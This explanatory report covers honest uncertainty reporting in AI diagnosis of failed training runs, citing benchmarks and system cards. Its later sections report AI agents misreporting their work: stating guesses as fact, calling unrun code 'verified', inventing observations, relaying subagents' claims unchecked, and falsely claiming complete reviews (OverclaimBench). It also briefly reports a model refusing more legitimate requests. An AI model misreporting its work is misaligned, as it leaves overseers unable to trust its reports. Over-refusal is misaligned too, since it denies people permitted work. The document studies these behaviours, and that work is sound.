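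| "Two tests confirmed the diagnosis" | "saw no spike", "the spike came back" | The tests counted against data and hardware. Their results fit an unstable optimizer, but other causes fit them too. |
| "which fixes the problem" | "Next test" | Nobody has run the job with the new setting. |
| "you can restart the full run" | "Please hold the full rerun" | There is a 29% chance that the cause lies elsewhere. |

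The overclaiming report could still be right, since the optimizer is the most likely cause. The report's most damaging words are probably "and the code", because a researcher who believes them will stop investigating the second most likely cause.

The phrase "counting only the four causes I considered" also matters because, as the previous section showed, adding a fifth possible cause, the combination of a particular batch and a particular model state, lowers the figure for the optimizer from 71% to 41%.

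An honest report would also include the assistant's own mistakes. If the assistant had left the same debugging option on in both tests, for example, the researcher would need to know.

Human engineers often leave such things out for fear of blame. Some software companies therefore hold blameless incident reviews, in which they look for the conditions that allowed a failure and do not punish the person who triggered it. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in a 2012 essay, *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. Google's 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering* includes a sample review with headings for what went well, what went wrong and where the team got lucky. A heading for luck would also be useful in reports on training runs, because a rerun sometimes succeeds for reasons unrelated to the fix.

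### Why the number matters

Suppose the full rerun takes 100,000 GPU-hours and is useless if the optimizer was not the cause. At 71% confidence, there is a 29% chance of that, so restarting at once wastes 0.29 × 100,000 = 29,000 GPU-hours on average. The two short reruns together use 2,000 GPU-hours. If they always showed correctly whether the optimizer was the cause, running them first would save 27,000 GPU-hours on average.

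More generally, let p be the confidence in the leading cause, C the cost of the full rerun and t the cost of the test. Testing first is cheaper when t < (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p < 1 − t/C. Here the threshold is 1 − 2,000/100,000, or 98%, so skipping the test would make sense only if the assistant were more than 98% sure.

Real cases are messier, and some of the complications favor restarting at once:

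- The test can be wrong. If one wrong diagnosis in ten passes it, the average waste after testing is 2,000 + 0.29 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 4,900 GPU-hours. That is still far below 29,000.
- The team may notice the failure early. If the spike would return after 10,000 GPU-hours and someone would then stop the job, restarting at once wastes only 2,900 on average, barely more than the test costs. A silent failure gives no such warning.
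- Waiting costs something. Suppose the test takes 20 hours on 100 GPUs while another 900 reserved for the run sit idle. The idle GPUs add 18,000 GPU-hours, for a total of 20,000.

Testing first is still better in each case, but only slightly if the failure would appear early. Because the test takes so few resources, the exact confidence hardly matters as long as the researcher knows it is well below 98%.

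The exact probability matters more when the test takes a lot of compute. Some faults appear only at full scale, so suppose a proper test takes 35,000 GPU-hours. The threshold for restarting without a test then falls to 65%. If the team is 71% confident that the optimizer is the cause, it should restart at once. But changing one of the example's rough estimates lowers that confidence to 59%, and then the team should test first. Readers can't make this choice if the report says only that the optimizer is "probably" the cause, and they may not know there is a choice if it leaves out "probably".

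Intelligence analysts have long struggled with words like "probably". In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA's Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%, but an official who read it had assumed a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

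American intelligence agencies now attach ranges to such words. Intelligence Community Directive 203, a 2015 standard for analysts, defines "likely" as 55 to 80%. For the invented run, that range corresponds to an average waste of 20,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. This is precise enough to justify the 2,000-hour test, but not to decide whether to run the 35,000-hour one.

The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An assistant can do the same by writing "about 70%, but this rests on my rough guesses about how each fault behaves". A bare "71%" would suggest more precision than the calculation has.

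### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents cover most of what an honest diagnosis needs. Anthropic released its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The two documents still give similar guidance on honest reporting.

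Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less certainty than it has. The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec defines honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In an earlier version, published in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) instructed models by default to use phrases such as "I think" or "it might be" and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. That default suits ordinary conversation, but a team choosing between a test and a rerun should ask for a percentage.

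The 2025 version also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. An assistant can't apply this ranking directly, because it doesn't know whether its answer is right. The order is also debatable for diagnosis. If the assistant labels a wrong guess as a guess and suggests a quick test for it, the team can rule out a possible cause, which can be more useful than no answer.

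OpenAI takes a similar view in its example of a hard mathematics problem. A flawed solution that flags a doubtful assumption counts as having minor issues, as does a reply that describes two failed approaches and admits that the problem remains unsolved. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is "This question is too hard for me." An honest account of failed attempts therefore ranks above both a confident wrong answer and giving up.

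Anthropic's constitution lists honesty about one's errors among the standards of a good professional. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on the German trade site KIberblick, reports that the 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on human oversight, which requires models to make errors and risks visible. Under the spec, models should also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even in what looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. On a cluster, side effects might include a changed setting or a deleted file.

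Anthropic asks Claude to be honest about what it did and did not do, and considers it dishonest to quietly hand over a weaker result as if it were full effort. In its 2025 Spec, OpenAI asked models to be forthright about their actions and treated withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. By that standard, an assistant lies by omission if it leaves out a test that counted against its diagnosis.

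The 2026 version adds rules for the use of memories and earlier conversations. KIberblick reports that models should separate what a user said from what they inferred, and should not claim to have saved or deleted something unless they know they did. OpenAI wrote these rules for personal context, but they are easy to apply to training runs too. An assistant that has sent a command to save a checkpoint should not report that the checkpoint was saved until it has seen the file. The model should state its assumption or ask before taking an expensive action, which surely includes a 100,000 GPU-hour rerun.

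These documents describe goals, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully meet them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models followed an earlier version of the Spec. They used 596 short conversations, each built around a single clause, and had another model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight clauses by importance. The prompts also leave out agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, so the scores are weak evidence of how honestly a model reports on a failed training run.

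### When hedging gets in the way

The honest report on the loss spike is more than three times as long as the overclaiming one. A researcher with an idle cluster may not want to read it, and might reasonably prefer an assistant that names a cause and gets on with the job. If every report comes with a page of caveats, people will skip them, including the one that matters.

Caution can also waste GPU-hours. Suppose the assistant is justifiably 99% sure of the cause. Restarting at once wastes only 1,000 GPU-hours on average. If the assistant writes "possibly the optimizer", the team will run the 2,000-GPU-hour test and may leave most of the cluster idle while it waits. If the assistant hedges like this in every report, readers also can't tell a 99% diagnosis from a 50% one.

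There is some evidence that models can become too cautious as they become more accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, compares the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer model hallucinated much less and was much less sycophantic, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. In cybersecurity tests of Claude Code, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones.

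This only weakly supports the objection, because the increase in discouraging responses was small and the two models differ in many ways. An assistant can also hedge without being discouraging, for example by writing "About 70%, not yet confirmed."

Studies of readers suggest that stating uncertainty helps, at least when the wording is right. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in the paper's title, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. An assistant should therefore probably write "I have not confirmed this" rather than "this remains unconfirmed".

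In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested how the wording and length of a language model's explanation affect people's confidence in its answer. Participants read models' answers to test questions, with explanations, and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants' judgments came closer to the answers' actual accuracy, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

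The participants in both studies were answering questions for an experiment, and an engineer who can open the logs and has a budget to protect may respond differently. Still, the finding about length makes the objection partly right. A researcher may see a page of careful detail, conclude that the assistant was thorough, and trust the diagnosis more than the evidence warrants, even if every sentence in the report is true.

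A diagnosis should state uncertainty where it would change what the reader does. The 2025 Model Spec had nearly the same rule of thumb. It told models to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence the user's behavior, and to be more explicit when the uncertainty was greater or a wrong answer would have worse consequences. When there were many details, OpenAI wanted the key points first and a fuller audit trail on request.

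For the loss spike, the key points fit in a few lines:

> The run most likely failed because of an unstable optimizer (about 70%), but I have not ruled out Monday's code change. I suggest running the two short jobs below before the full rerun. They need 2,000 GPU-hours and should show which was the cause. The full record is attached.

This report is shorter than the overclaiming one and includes the one doubt that should stop the researcher from restarting immediately. The 2% chance of a hardware fault and the failed attempt to inspect the optimizer's state can go in the attached record, because neither would change what the researcher does today. If the spike returns in both short reruns, the researcher will need that record to decide what to try next.

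## How well do AI systems find root causes?

A researcher who reads "about 70%" in a report also needs to know how often the assistant's diagnoses are right. Evaluators can measure this when they know the true cause, because either engineers found it or someone planted the fault. OpenAI has tested its models on bugs from its own research, which are similar to the problems in a failed training run. Most other tests use failures in cloud services.

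### Bugs from OpenAI's own research

OpenAI's first test of this kind was OpenAI-Proof Q&A. It consisted of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The problems included unexpected drops in performance, odd training metrics and subtle coding errors. The model received the code and the files left over from the failed work, and had to explain what had gone wrong. OpenAI's models from 2025 solved only a few percent of the problems.

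OpenAI still listed the test in its system card for GPT-5.2-Codex but dropped it in July from the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. The low scores are therefore poor evidence of what the models could do, since an expert with the same files might have failed too. When a problem can't be solved, the best answer is that the available files aren't enough to identify the cause, but a test that rewards only correct causes gives no credit for that answer.

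The replacement is the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, a set of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It also includes six tasks that resemble silent failures. In these, the model must rediscover misbehavior or a flawed training environment without any hint about what to look for.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% in September, or 32 of the 41 bugs. The test is so small that, if the bugs were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 88%. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna scored slightly lower than their predecessors, so a team can't assume that a newer model is better at debugging.

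The best current model may do better than 78%. OpenAI considered Astra's debugging score too low to indicate "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level in its risk framework. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The rating covers more than debugging, so it can't be converted into a success rate.

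Each bug in the test took a skilled person hours or days to solve. Leaving out easier bugs probably lowers the score. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody ever solved, because OpenAI would have no correct answer to grade against, and this probably raises the score.

The score also doesn't show how Astra described the nine bugs it missed. Wrong answers labeled as guesses would do a researcher little harm, but if Astra presented all 41 diagnoses with equal certainty, it would mislead the researcher about one time in five.

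OpenAI's NanoGPT test also involves training, but it measures speedup rather than diagnosis. An AI system gets one GPU and has to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Its score is the fraction of the original training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times the original speed. Finding bottlenecks helps, but a system can also do well by trying many changes and keeping those that work, without learning why they work. OpenAI cautions that success on this task does not demonstrate an ability to run training at the largest scale.

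### Right answers without the evidence

Researchers have published much more on diagnosing cloud services. In *LLM4Log*, Ma, Yang and Chen (2026) found 145 papers on analyzing software logs with language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Finding root causes was one of the fastest-growing topics. A cloud application often consists of dozens of small programs that call one another over a network, so the program that reports an error may be several steps away from the one that caused it.

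Most tests in this field grade only the final answer. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, also graded the investigation behind it. Their benchmark has 754 cases with 57 types of fault, in two applications called OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. They built and scored each case as follows:

1. They planted a fault in a running copy of the application and confirmed that it caused the intended failure.
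2. They saved the state of the system, along with the logs and measurements from the incident.
3. They gave the AI agent a user's complaint, a set of diagnostic tools, and lists of the components and fault types it could choose from. The tools returned the saved data, so every agent investigated exactly the same incident.
4. The agent named a faulty component and a fault type. Wang and colleagues compared this answer with the fault they had planted.
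5. They separately compared the agent's tool calls, and what those calls returned, with a list of facts that someone would need to establish to justify the answer.

In one TrainTicket case, a user complains that payments are failing. The fault is a database that has become read-only. To show this, the agent has to look up the payment service's dependencies, pick the order service and read its logs, which contain rejected attempts to write data. An agent that guessed "read-only database" after seeing the complaint would get full marks for its answer but few for its evidence.

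The list of required facts also records which facts depend on others, and it allows for different observations that establish the same fact. An agent therefore doesn't have to follow one expert's exact sequence of commands. Wang and colleagues graded what the agent looked at and ignored its description of its own reasoning, which might not match what it did.

The evaluation covered eleven models. The last row of this table is calculated from the two rows above it, using the fact that GPT-5 can't have been right more often than the best model.

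| Share of all cases | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, average of eleven models | 59% | 49% |
| Correct answer, best model | 78% | 68% |
| GPT-5: correct answer, incomplete evidence | 33.1% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5: correct answer, complete evidence | at most 45% | at most 39% |

At least 42% of GPT-5's correct diagnoses therefore lacked some of the required evidence. Wang and colleagues inspected the agents' transcripts and found that some agents had answered correctly without tracing the failure to the affected service or without doing the checks needed to confirm the cause.

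A correct diagnosis with a missing step isn't necessarily a lucky guess. An engineer who has seen the same fault twenty times can often recognize it from two clues, and further checks would waste time. The facts the benchmark requires also reflect its designers' view of how much evidence is enough. But recognition works best for common faults, and a researcher reading only the answer can't tell whether the assistant recognized the fault or picked the cause that looked most likely.

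These unsupported answers weren't dishonest, because the agents could return only a component and a fault type and had no way to mark an answer as a guess. An assistant that writes a full report can say when it is guessing, and the high rate of incomplete evidence suggests that it might often need to.

The software around the model also affects the results. Different ways of organizing the agent's work, all using GLM-5.1, gave similar accuracy but very different rates of complete evidence. Using more computation did not consistently improve either. A team could compare several setups and choose one that gathers more complete evidence, without necessarily giving up accuracy.

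OpenAI had a similar grading problem with SEC-bench Pro, a test in which models look for security flaws and write an input that triggers each one. The public grader could not reliably determine whether the flaw a model triggered came from the intended source files. OpenAI added a second agent that reviews the transcript and checks whether repairing those files makes the input harmless. This check is close to a rerun with one change and is stricter than matching a label.

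### Reasoning errors and invented causes

Mistakes in a transcript can also make a diagnosis doubtful before anyone knows the true cause. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) ran six openly available models on 48,000 simulated cloud failures, at an average of about seven minutes each. To study the models' reasoning without the complications of a large agent system, they gave each model a prepared list of alerts and a few simple tools for looking up how the parts of the system were connected. The model had to give a reason each time it used a tool, then return a ranked list of possible causes, each with a path by which the fault could have spread.

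Riddell and colleagues sorted the reasoning errors into 16 types. Another language model then labeled the transcripts, and people rated how well it did. One type of error is blaming an event that happened after its supposed effect. An assistant would make this mistake if it blamed a loss spike at step 41,200 on a network error logged at step 41,350. The explanation may sound reasonable, but a reader can catch the error in a few seconds by comparing the step numbers.

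The study also found that some types of error predict whether the final diagnosis is correct. A reader can treat these errors as a warning even when the conclusion seems plausible.

An assistant that searches the minutes before a crash for something unusual will almost always find it. Riddell and colleagues raised an alert whenever a measurement was more than three standard deviations from its mean. If healthy values follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them will cross that line by chance, so a cluster that records 10,000 measurements a minute would raise about 27 false alerts every minute.

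An assistant that can't search has even less information. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) uses reports that engineers at Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub published after incidents. It keeps the details available when each incident was first reported and removes sentences that gave away the cause. Language models then write the root cause in their own words.

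Such a description often fits many causes. If users in one region can't log in, the cause could be an expired certificate, a bad configuration change or an overloaded database, and the model has no logs to choose among them. It can still write a fluent paragraph about an expired certificate. Unless the model labels that paragraph as a guess, the explanation is a hallucination, and an engineer may find it convincing because certificates do expire.

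Free-text answers are also hard to grade. As Riddell and colleagues point out, many studies score them by how similar their wording or meaning is to the engineers' explanation, which can hide errors in the diagnosis. An invented example shows why. Suppose the correct explanation is "The loss became NaN at step 4000 because one data file was corrupted", and two assistants give these answers:

- "The loss became NaN at step 4000 because the learning rate was too high."
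- "A damaged shard of training text produced invalid values."

The first answer is wrong and the second is right. A common way to measure overlap is to double the number of shared words and divide by the total number of words in both texts. The first answer has 14 words and shares 9 of them with the 13-word explanation, so it scores 2 × 9 / (14 + 13), or 0.67. The second shares no words and scores 0. The first assistant earned nearly all of its points by repeating the symptom, which the researcher already knew. The second answer would get a fairer score from a measure that compares meanings, but the first could still gain points for describing the same incident.

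Even people don't always agree on the cause. Tran and colleagues had two annotators independently extract the summary, cause and fix from each report, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 to 0.91 for the Microsoft and Google reports, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. The annotators disagreed even though they were reading finished reports by engineers who had already solved the problem. Part of a model's apparent error rate may therefore come from unclear answers in the benchmark.

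### When the data can't identify the cause

Sometimes the measurements don't contain enough information to find the cause, however well the assistant reasons. In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) built a test that let them control whether the measurements were sufficient. They simulated simple mechanical systems, such as a bouncing ball, and in some runs changed one property partway through, such as gravity or the ball's mass. The agent received the measurements and had to pick the changed property from a list or answer that nothing had changed.

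Bendinelli and colleagues tried to remove cases that no one could solve. There were three kinds, and each has a counterpart in training:

- The change had no visible effect. A ball's bounciness doesn't matter after its last bounce. In training, a bug in the code that saves checkpoints has no effect until someone restarts from one.
- The data could not show that anything had changed. If the ball's bounciness changes before its first bounce, the run looks the same as if the ball had always had the new value. A server that was slow from the first step may likewise look normal for that job.
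- Two changes had the same effect. Once the ball is resting on the ground, its sensor reading depends on mass multiplied by gravity, so doubling either one gives the same result. In AMD's slow run, the existing measurements could not separate uneven routing from the penalty meant to correct it.

Real training runs have no such filter. When two causes would leave the same logs, an honest assistant says that only an experiment can tell them apart. An assistant that picks one anyway may be right half the time just by guessing.

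Noise makes small changes harder to detect. One of TraceBench's filters keeps a case only if the change's effect is more than twice the size of the random measurement error in at least one measurement. A second setting has four times as much noise, so an effect that was twice the size of the noise in the first setting is only half its size in the second. An agent may still detect it by averaging many readings, but could miss it by glancing at the curve. Likewise, a 1% slowdown in training is easy to see if step times normally vary by 0.1%, but easy to miss if they vary by 5%.

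Bendinelli and colleagues tested four agents, which did much better when they had a description of the system and of what each measurement meant. A researcher who asks an assistant about a failed run can help in the same way by explaining what the team's custom metrics measure. The agents generally did worse when they had to write a program to make the diagnosis than when they answered directly, so an assistant that diagnoses one failure correctly may not be able to turn its method into a reliable automatic check.

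The list of possible answers makes the test easier than real diagnosis. It has five options, four properties that might have changed and the option that none did, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time if all five were equally common. The list also always includes the correct answer, which isn't guaranteed when diagnosing a real training run. Cloud-OpsBench has the same limitation, though its list is longer.

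### What carries over to training runs

The cloud results are most relevant to assistants that can read data but can't run experiments. AMD set up its diagnostic tool this way, and the agents in Cloud-OpsBench had the same restriction because they queried saved data. In both settings, the symptom can appear far from the fault, and the assistant has to decide which of many logs to open. There is no obvious reason why a model that stops investigating once it has a plausible answer in a cloud application would behave differently on a GPU cluster.

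The accuracy figures carry over less well to training failures, which may be harder to diagnose than the cloud failures. The cloud agents started from a failure that a user had noticed, whereas about half the problems that Amazon's Plumbline found in training software were silent. Riddell and colleagues assumed a single fault behind each set of alerts, but several of the training failures described earlier needed two conditions at once. Some training failures also don't recur reliably when an engineer reruns the job.

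On the other hand, an assistant that can run small jobs has an advantage that the agents in these tests lacked. Today's models are also more capable than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. These differences would shift the success rate in opposite directions, so neither 59% nor 49% is a reliable estimate for training runs. OpenAI's 78% is a better guide for a strong model working on bugs from machine-learning research, although it comes from a small test of the company's own models on its own code.

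### Does stated confidence predict correctness?

To help a researcher decide whether to trust a particular diagnosis, an assistant has to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The researcher can't judge a single diagnosis from an average success rate.

*PACE-LM* (2023), by Dylan Zhang and colleagues, presents an early method for estimating confidence in diagnoses of cloud incidents. The method treats the system that proposes the cause as a black box and uses a second language model, GPT-4, to judge the proposal. It first retrieves similar past incidents, and GPT-4 rates whether they provide enough information to judge the new one. GPT-4 then rates the proposed cause against those incidents. A final step uses cases with known answers to combine the two ratings into one confidence score. Zhang and colleagues reported that the scores were well calibrated and that the method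 worked with several systems for proposing causes.

The first rating is the most useful idea for training runs because it separates a cause that looks wrong from a case with too little evidence to judge. But the method depends on having similar past incidents that were solved. A large cloud company has thousands of these, while a team training a new kind of model may have none that resemble its latest failure.

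Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group diagnoses by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the diagnoses. Suppose an assistant gives 60 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 45 (75%) are right, a gap of 15 points. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and 22 (55%) are right, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 points.

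An assistant can have a low calibration error without helping users tell good diagnoses from bad ones. For example, an assistant with 59% accuracy could attach "59%" to every diagnosis and have an error of zero. Suppose a second assistant with the same overall accuracy gives half its diagnoses 90% confidence and the other half 28%, and is right at those rates. It is just as well calibrated and much more useful, because its confidence figures separate the more reliable diagnoses from the less reliable ones.

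The previous section's example shows how much compute the difference can save. A full rerun took 100,000 GPU-hours, a proper test took 35,000, and restarting without a test made sense only above 65% confidence. With the first assistant, the team would test every time, using 35,000 GPU-hours per failure. With the second, it would restart at once in half the cases, wasting an average of 10,000 GPU-hours in each, and test in the other half. The average would fall to 22,500 GPU-hours per failure, although the second assistant finds the right cause no more often than the first.

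### How confident should a diagnosis be by default?

Without specific evidence about a failure, an assistant's best estimate of its own accuracy is its success rate on similar cases. That rate is about 78% for GPT-6 Astra on research bugs like those in OpenAI's test. For a weaker model or a less familiar kind of failure, roughly 50 to 60% is more reasonable, in line with the average cloud scores. These figures are rough, but none of the results supports a starting estimate of 95%, and saying "I found the root cause" implies at least that much confidence.

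The default should also depend on the type of fault. The models in Cloud-OpsBench had particular trouble with performance problems and code faults, both of which are common in training. The default should be lower when the assistant had no list of possible causes to choose from, since the cloud agents had such a list and were still wrong in 41 to 51% of cases on average.

A further test can quickly raise the probability that a diagnosis is right. Suppose a rerun without the suspected cause has a 90% chance of succeeding if the diagnosis is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. A successful rerun then multiplies the odds in favor of the diagnosis by nine, which raises the 78% diagnosis to about 97% and a 50% diagnosis to 90%. This only applies to a rerun the model hasn't already done, because the models' success rates already reflect any checks they made while investigating. A clean rerun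 should raise the assistant's confidence by less if the failure sometimes goes away by itself, like the K2-Horizon spikes.

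## How often do AI agents misreport guesses, checks and failed experiments?

A clean rerun makes a diagnosis more credible only if someone did the rerun. The researcher usually learns about it from the assistant's report, so they need to know how often such reports misdescribe the work behind them. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering and from agents that do scientific research. Much of that work resembles diagnosing a failed training run, because the agent searches logs, runs tests and writes up what it found.

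### Anthropic's review of 886 everyday uses

In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of the same model. As part of its testing, the company examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff, looking for work that fell short of what a competent researcher or engineer would do. Three groups of problems concern honest reporting:

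- In 41 uses, Claude stated an unverified guess as fact.
- In 16 uses, it reported work as done or verified when it was not.
- In 3 uses, it invented details that it had never observed.

Claude made one of the 41 guesses while monitoring a software release. An engineer had just switched on a change to live software and asked Claude to watch for trouble. About six minutes later, Claude reported that the release looked healthy and that error levels had not changed at all. After an hour, it still saw no reason to switch the change off. But Claude had searched the logs for only one error name, and 77,000 errors had built up under other names.

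After the incident was discovered, Claude estimated that it had affected between 37,000 and 54,000 requests. The real figure was about a million. Claude's estimate missed requests that hung until the user gave up or an hour passed, because these never produced the log entry it was counting.

Claude then blamed the release for a third type of error. The engineer found this odd and questioned it. Claude compared the times and saw that the alert had fired about three and a half minutes before the change went live. Claude had copied the claim from a subagent, a separate instance of the model assigned part of the work, without checking whether the order of events made sense. It later acknowledged that this was the third time the engineer had caught a real mistake by raising doubts.

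Claude's first message was based on a correct count of zero for the one error it had searched for. An honest report would have been "I found no cases of this error in the first ten minutes, and I have not searched for others." That would have taken no extra work to write, and the engineer would have known that someone still had to check for other errors.

In a case from the second group, an engineer asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude checked the code without running it, then described the result as "verified end-to-end". The engineer ran the report immediately, and it failed.

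The third group includes a supposed security flaw. Claude suspected that when two password stores held entries with the same name, the software might pick either one, so one customer could end up using another's credentials. It called the choice "indeterminate". When the engineer asked for proof, Claude found that it had opened a test session but never used it. It admitted that "indeterminate" implied it had seen the results vary, when it had never checked. An assistant diagnosing a training run could make the same mistake, for example by listing a rerun as inconclusive when it had created the job but never started it.

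### What the counts measure

Anthropic used Claude to search the transcripts with two prompts, one for issues that were unambiguously a problem and seemed fixable, and one for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the issues and chose examples to publish, partly for their severity and partly because they were representative and easy to understand.

The 41 guesses affected 4.6% of uses, the 16 false reports of finished work 1.8%, and the 3 inventions 0.3%. These rates are per use, so they don't measure how often individual claims are wrong. A use can run to hundreds of messages, or it may give the model nothing to guess about.

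The published counts are compatible with guesses stated as fact being rare overall but common in diagnoses. If each use contained 20 factual statements, and each of the 41 contained a single guess stated as fact, such guesses would make up about 0.2% of all statements. If only 200 of the uses involved finding the cause of something, and all 41 guesses came from those, an engineer who asked for a diagnosis would get a guess stated as fact about one time in five.

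The counts also omit anything that Claude overlooked in the transcripts or that was too minor for either prompt. Anthropic describes four other sessions that it considers typical, most of them chosen because a grader scored their value near the middle of their category. In one, Claude described a code change as "verified by tonight's run", although it had edited the code after that run. In another, it was confident but wrong about how customers run the company's software. Anthropic rates both sessions as largely successful. Four sessions are far too few to estimate a rate, but these two suggest that small misreports are more common in ordinary work than the counts alone indicate.

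### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured one kind of false report much more precisely. In their test, OverclaimBench, they have an agent review a set of files, then compare the files it reports reading with the files it opened.

The test has five tasks: planning a software team's work from its list of open tasks, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a configuration for cloud servers, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. In every task, the files are short enough for the model to read at once. The tools work, and the prompts don't encourage the agent to hide anything. They also include a request to report how it chose the scope of its review.

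Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared in no other file. This standard is generous, since one such line per file was enough to pass. A second model then read the agent's final message and saved report to judge whether the agent had admitted the gap in each incomplete review, left it unmentioned, or claimed the review was complete.

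The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the untouched files. The table gives the counts for five of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Runs that missed at least one file | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
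| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Claude Opus 5 always described what it had examined, but its description was false in more than half of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had left unexamined. If a diagnosis from a model like Grok-4.6 doesn't list the data files as unexamined, a researcher shouldn't assume that the assistant checked them.

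False claims of a complete review were also associated with worse work. Smyth and colleagues hid one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. An admission is therefore not a sign of a good investigation, but readers can learn from it that they need to keep looking.

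In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents with subagents covered more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, 83 to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model. An agent that delegates has more claims to pass on without having seen the evidence, as in the release-monitoring case. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

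Developers have begun to look for misreporting in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success as a misaligned behavior in coding work. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 includes separate tests of whether the model reports flawed results uncritically, summarizes its code dishonestly, investigates lazily or shows overconfidence.

The percentages from OverclaimBench don't apply directly to other work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Still, searching the logs of several hundred GPUs is at least as tedious as reviewing a repository, and an assistant will rarely read every log.

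### Real coding sessions

Transluce, an organization that investigates AI behavior, studied about 8,600 sessions in which developers used coding agents for their own work (Selena Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own staff.

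A language model judged whether the agent had oversold its success, for example by declaring an unfinished task done or by concealing an error. The judge classed a case as severe only if the behavior was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences such as damage that is hard to undo. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions.

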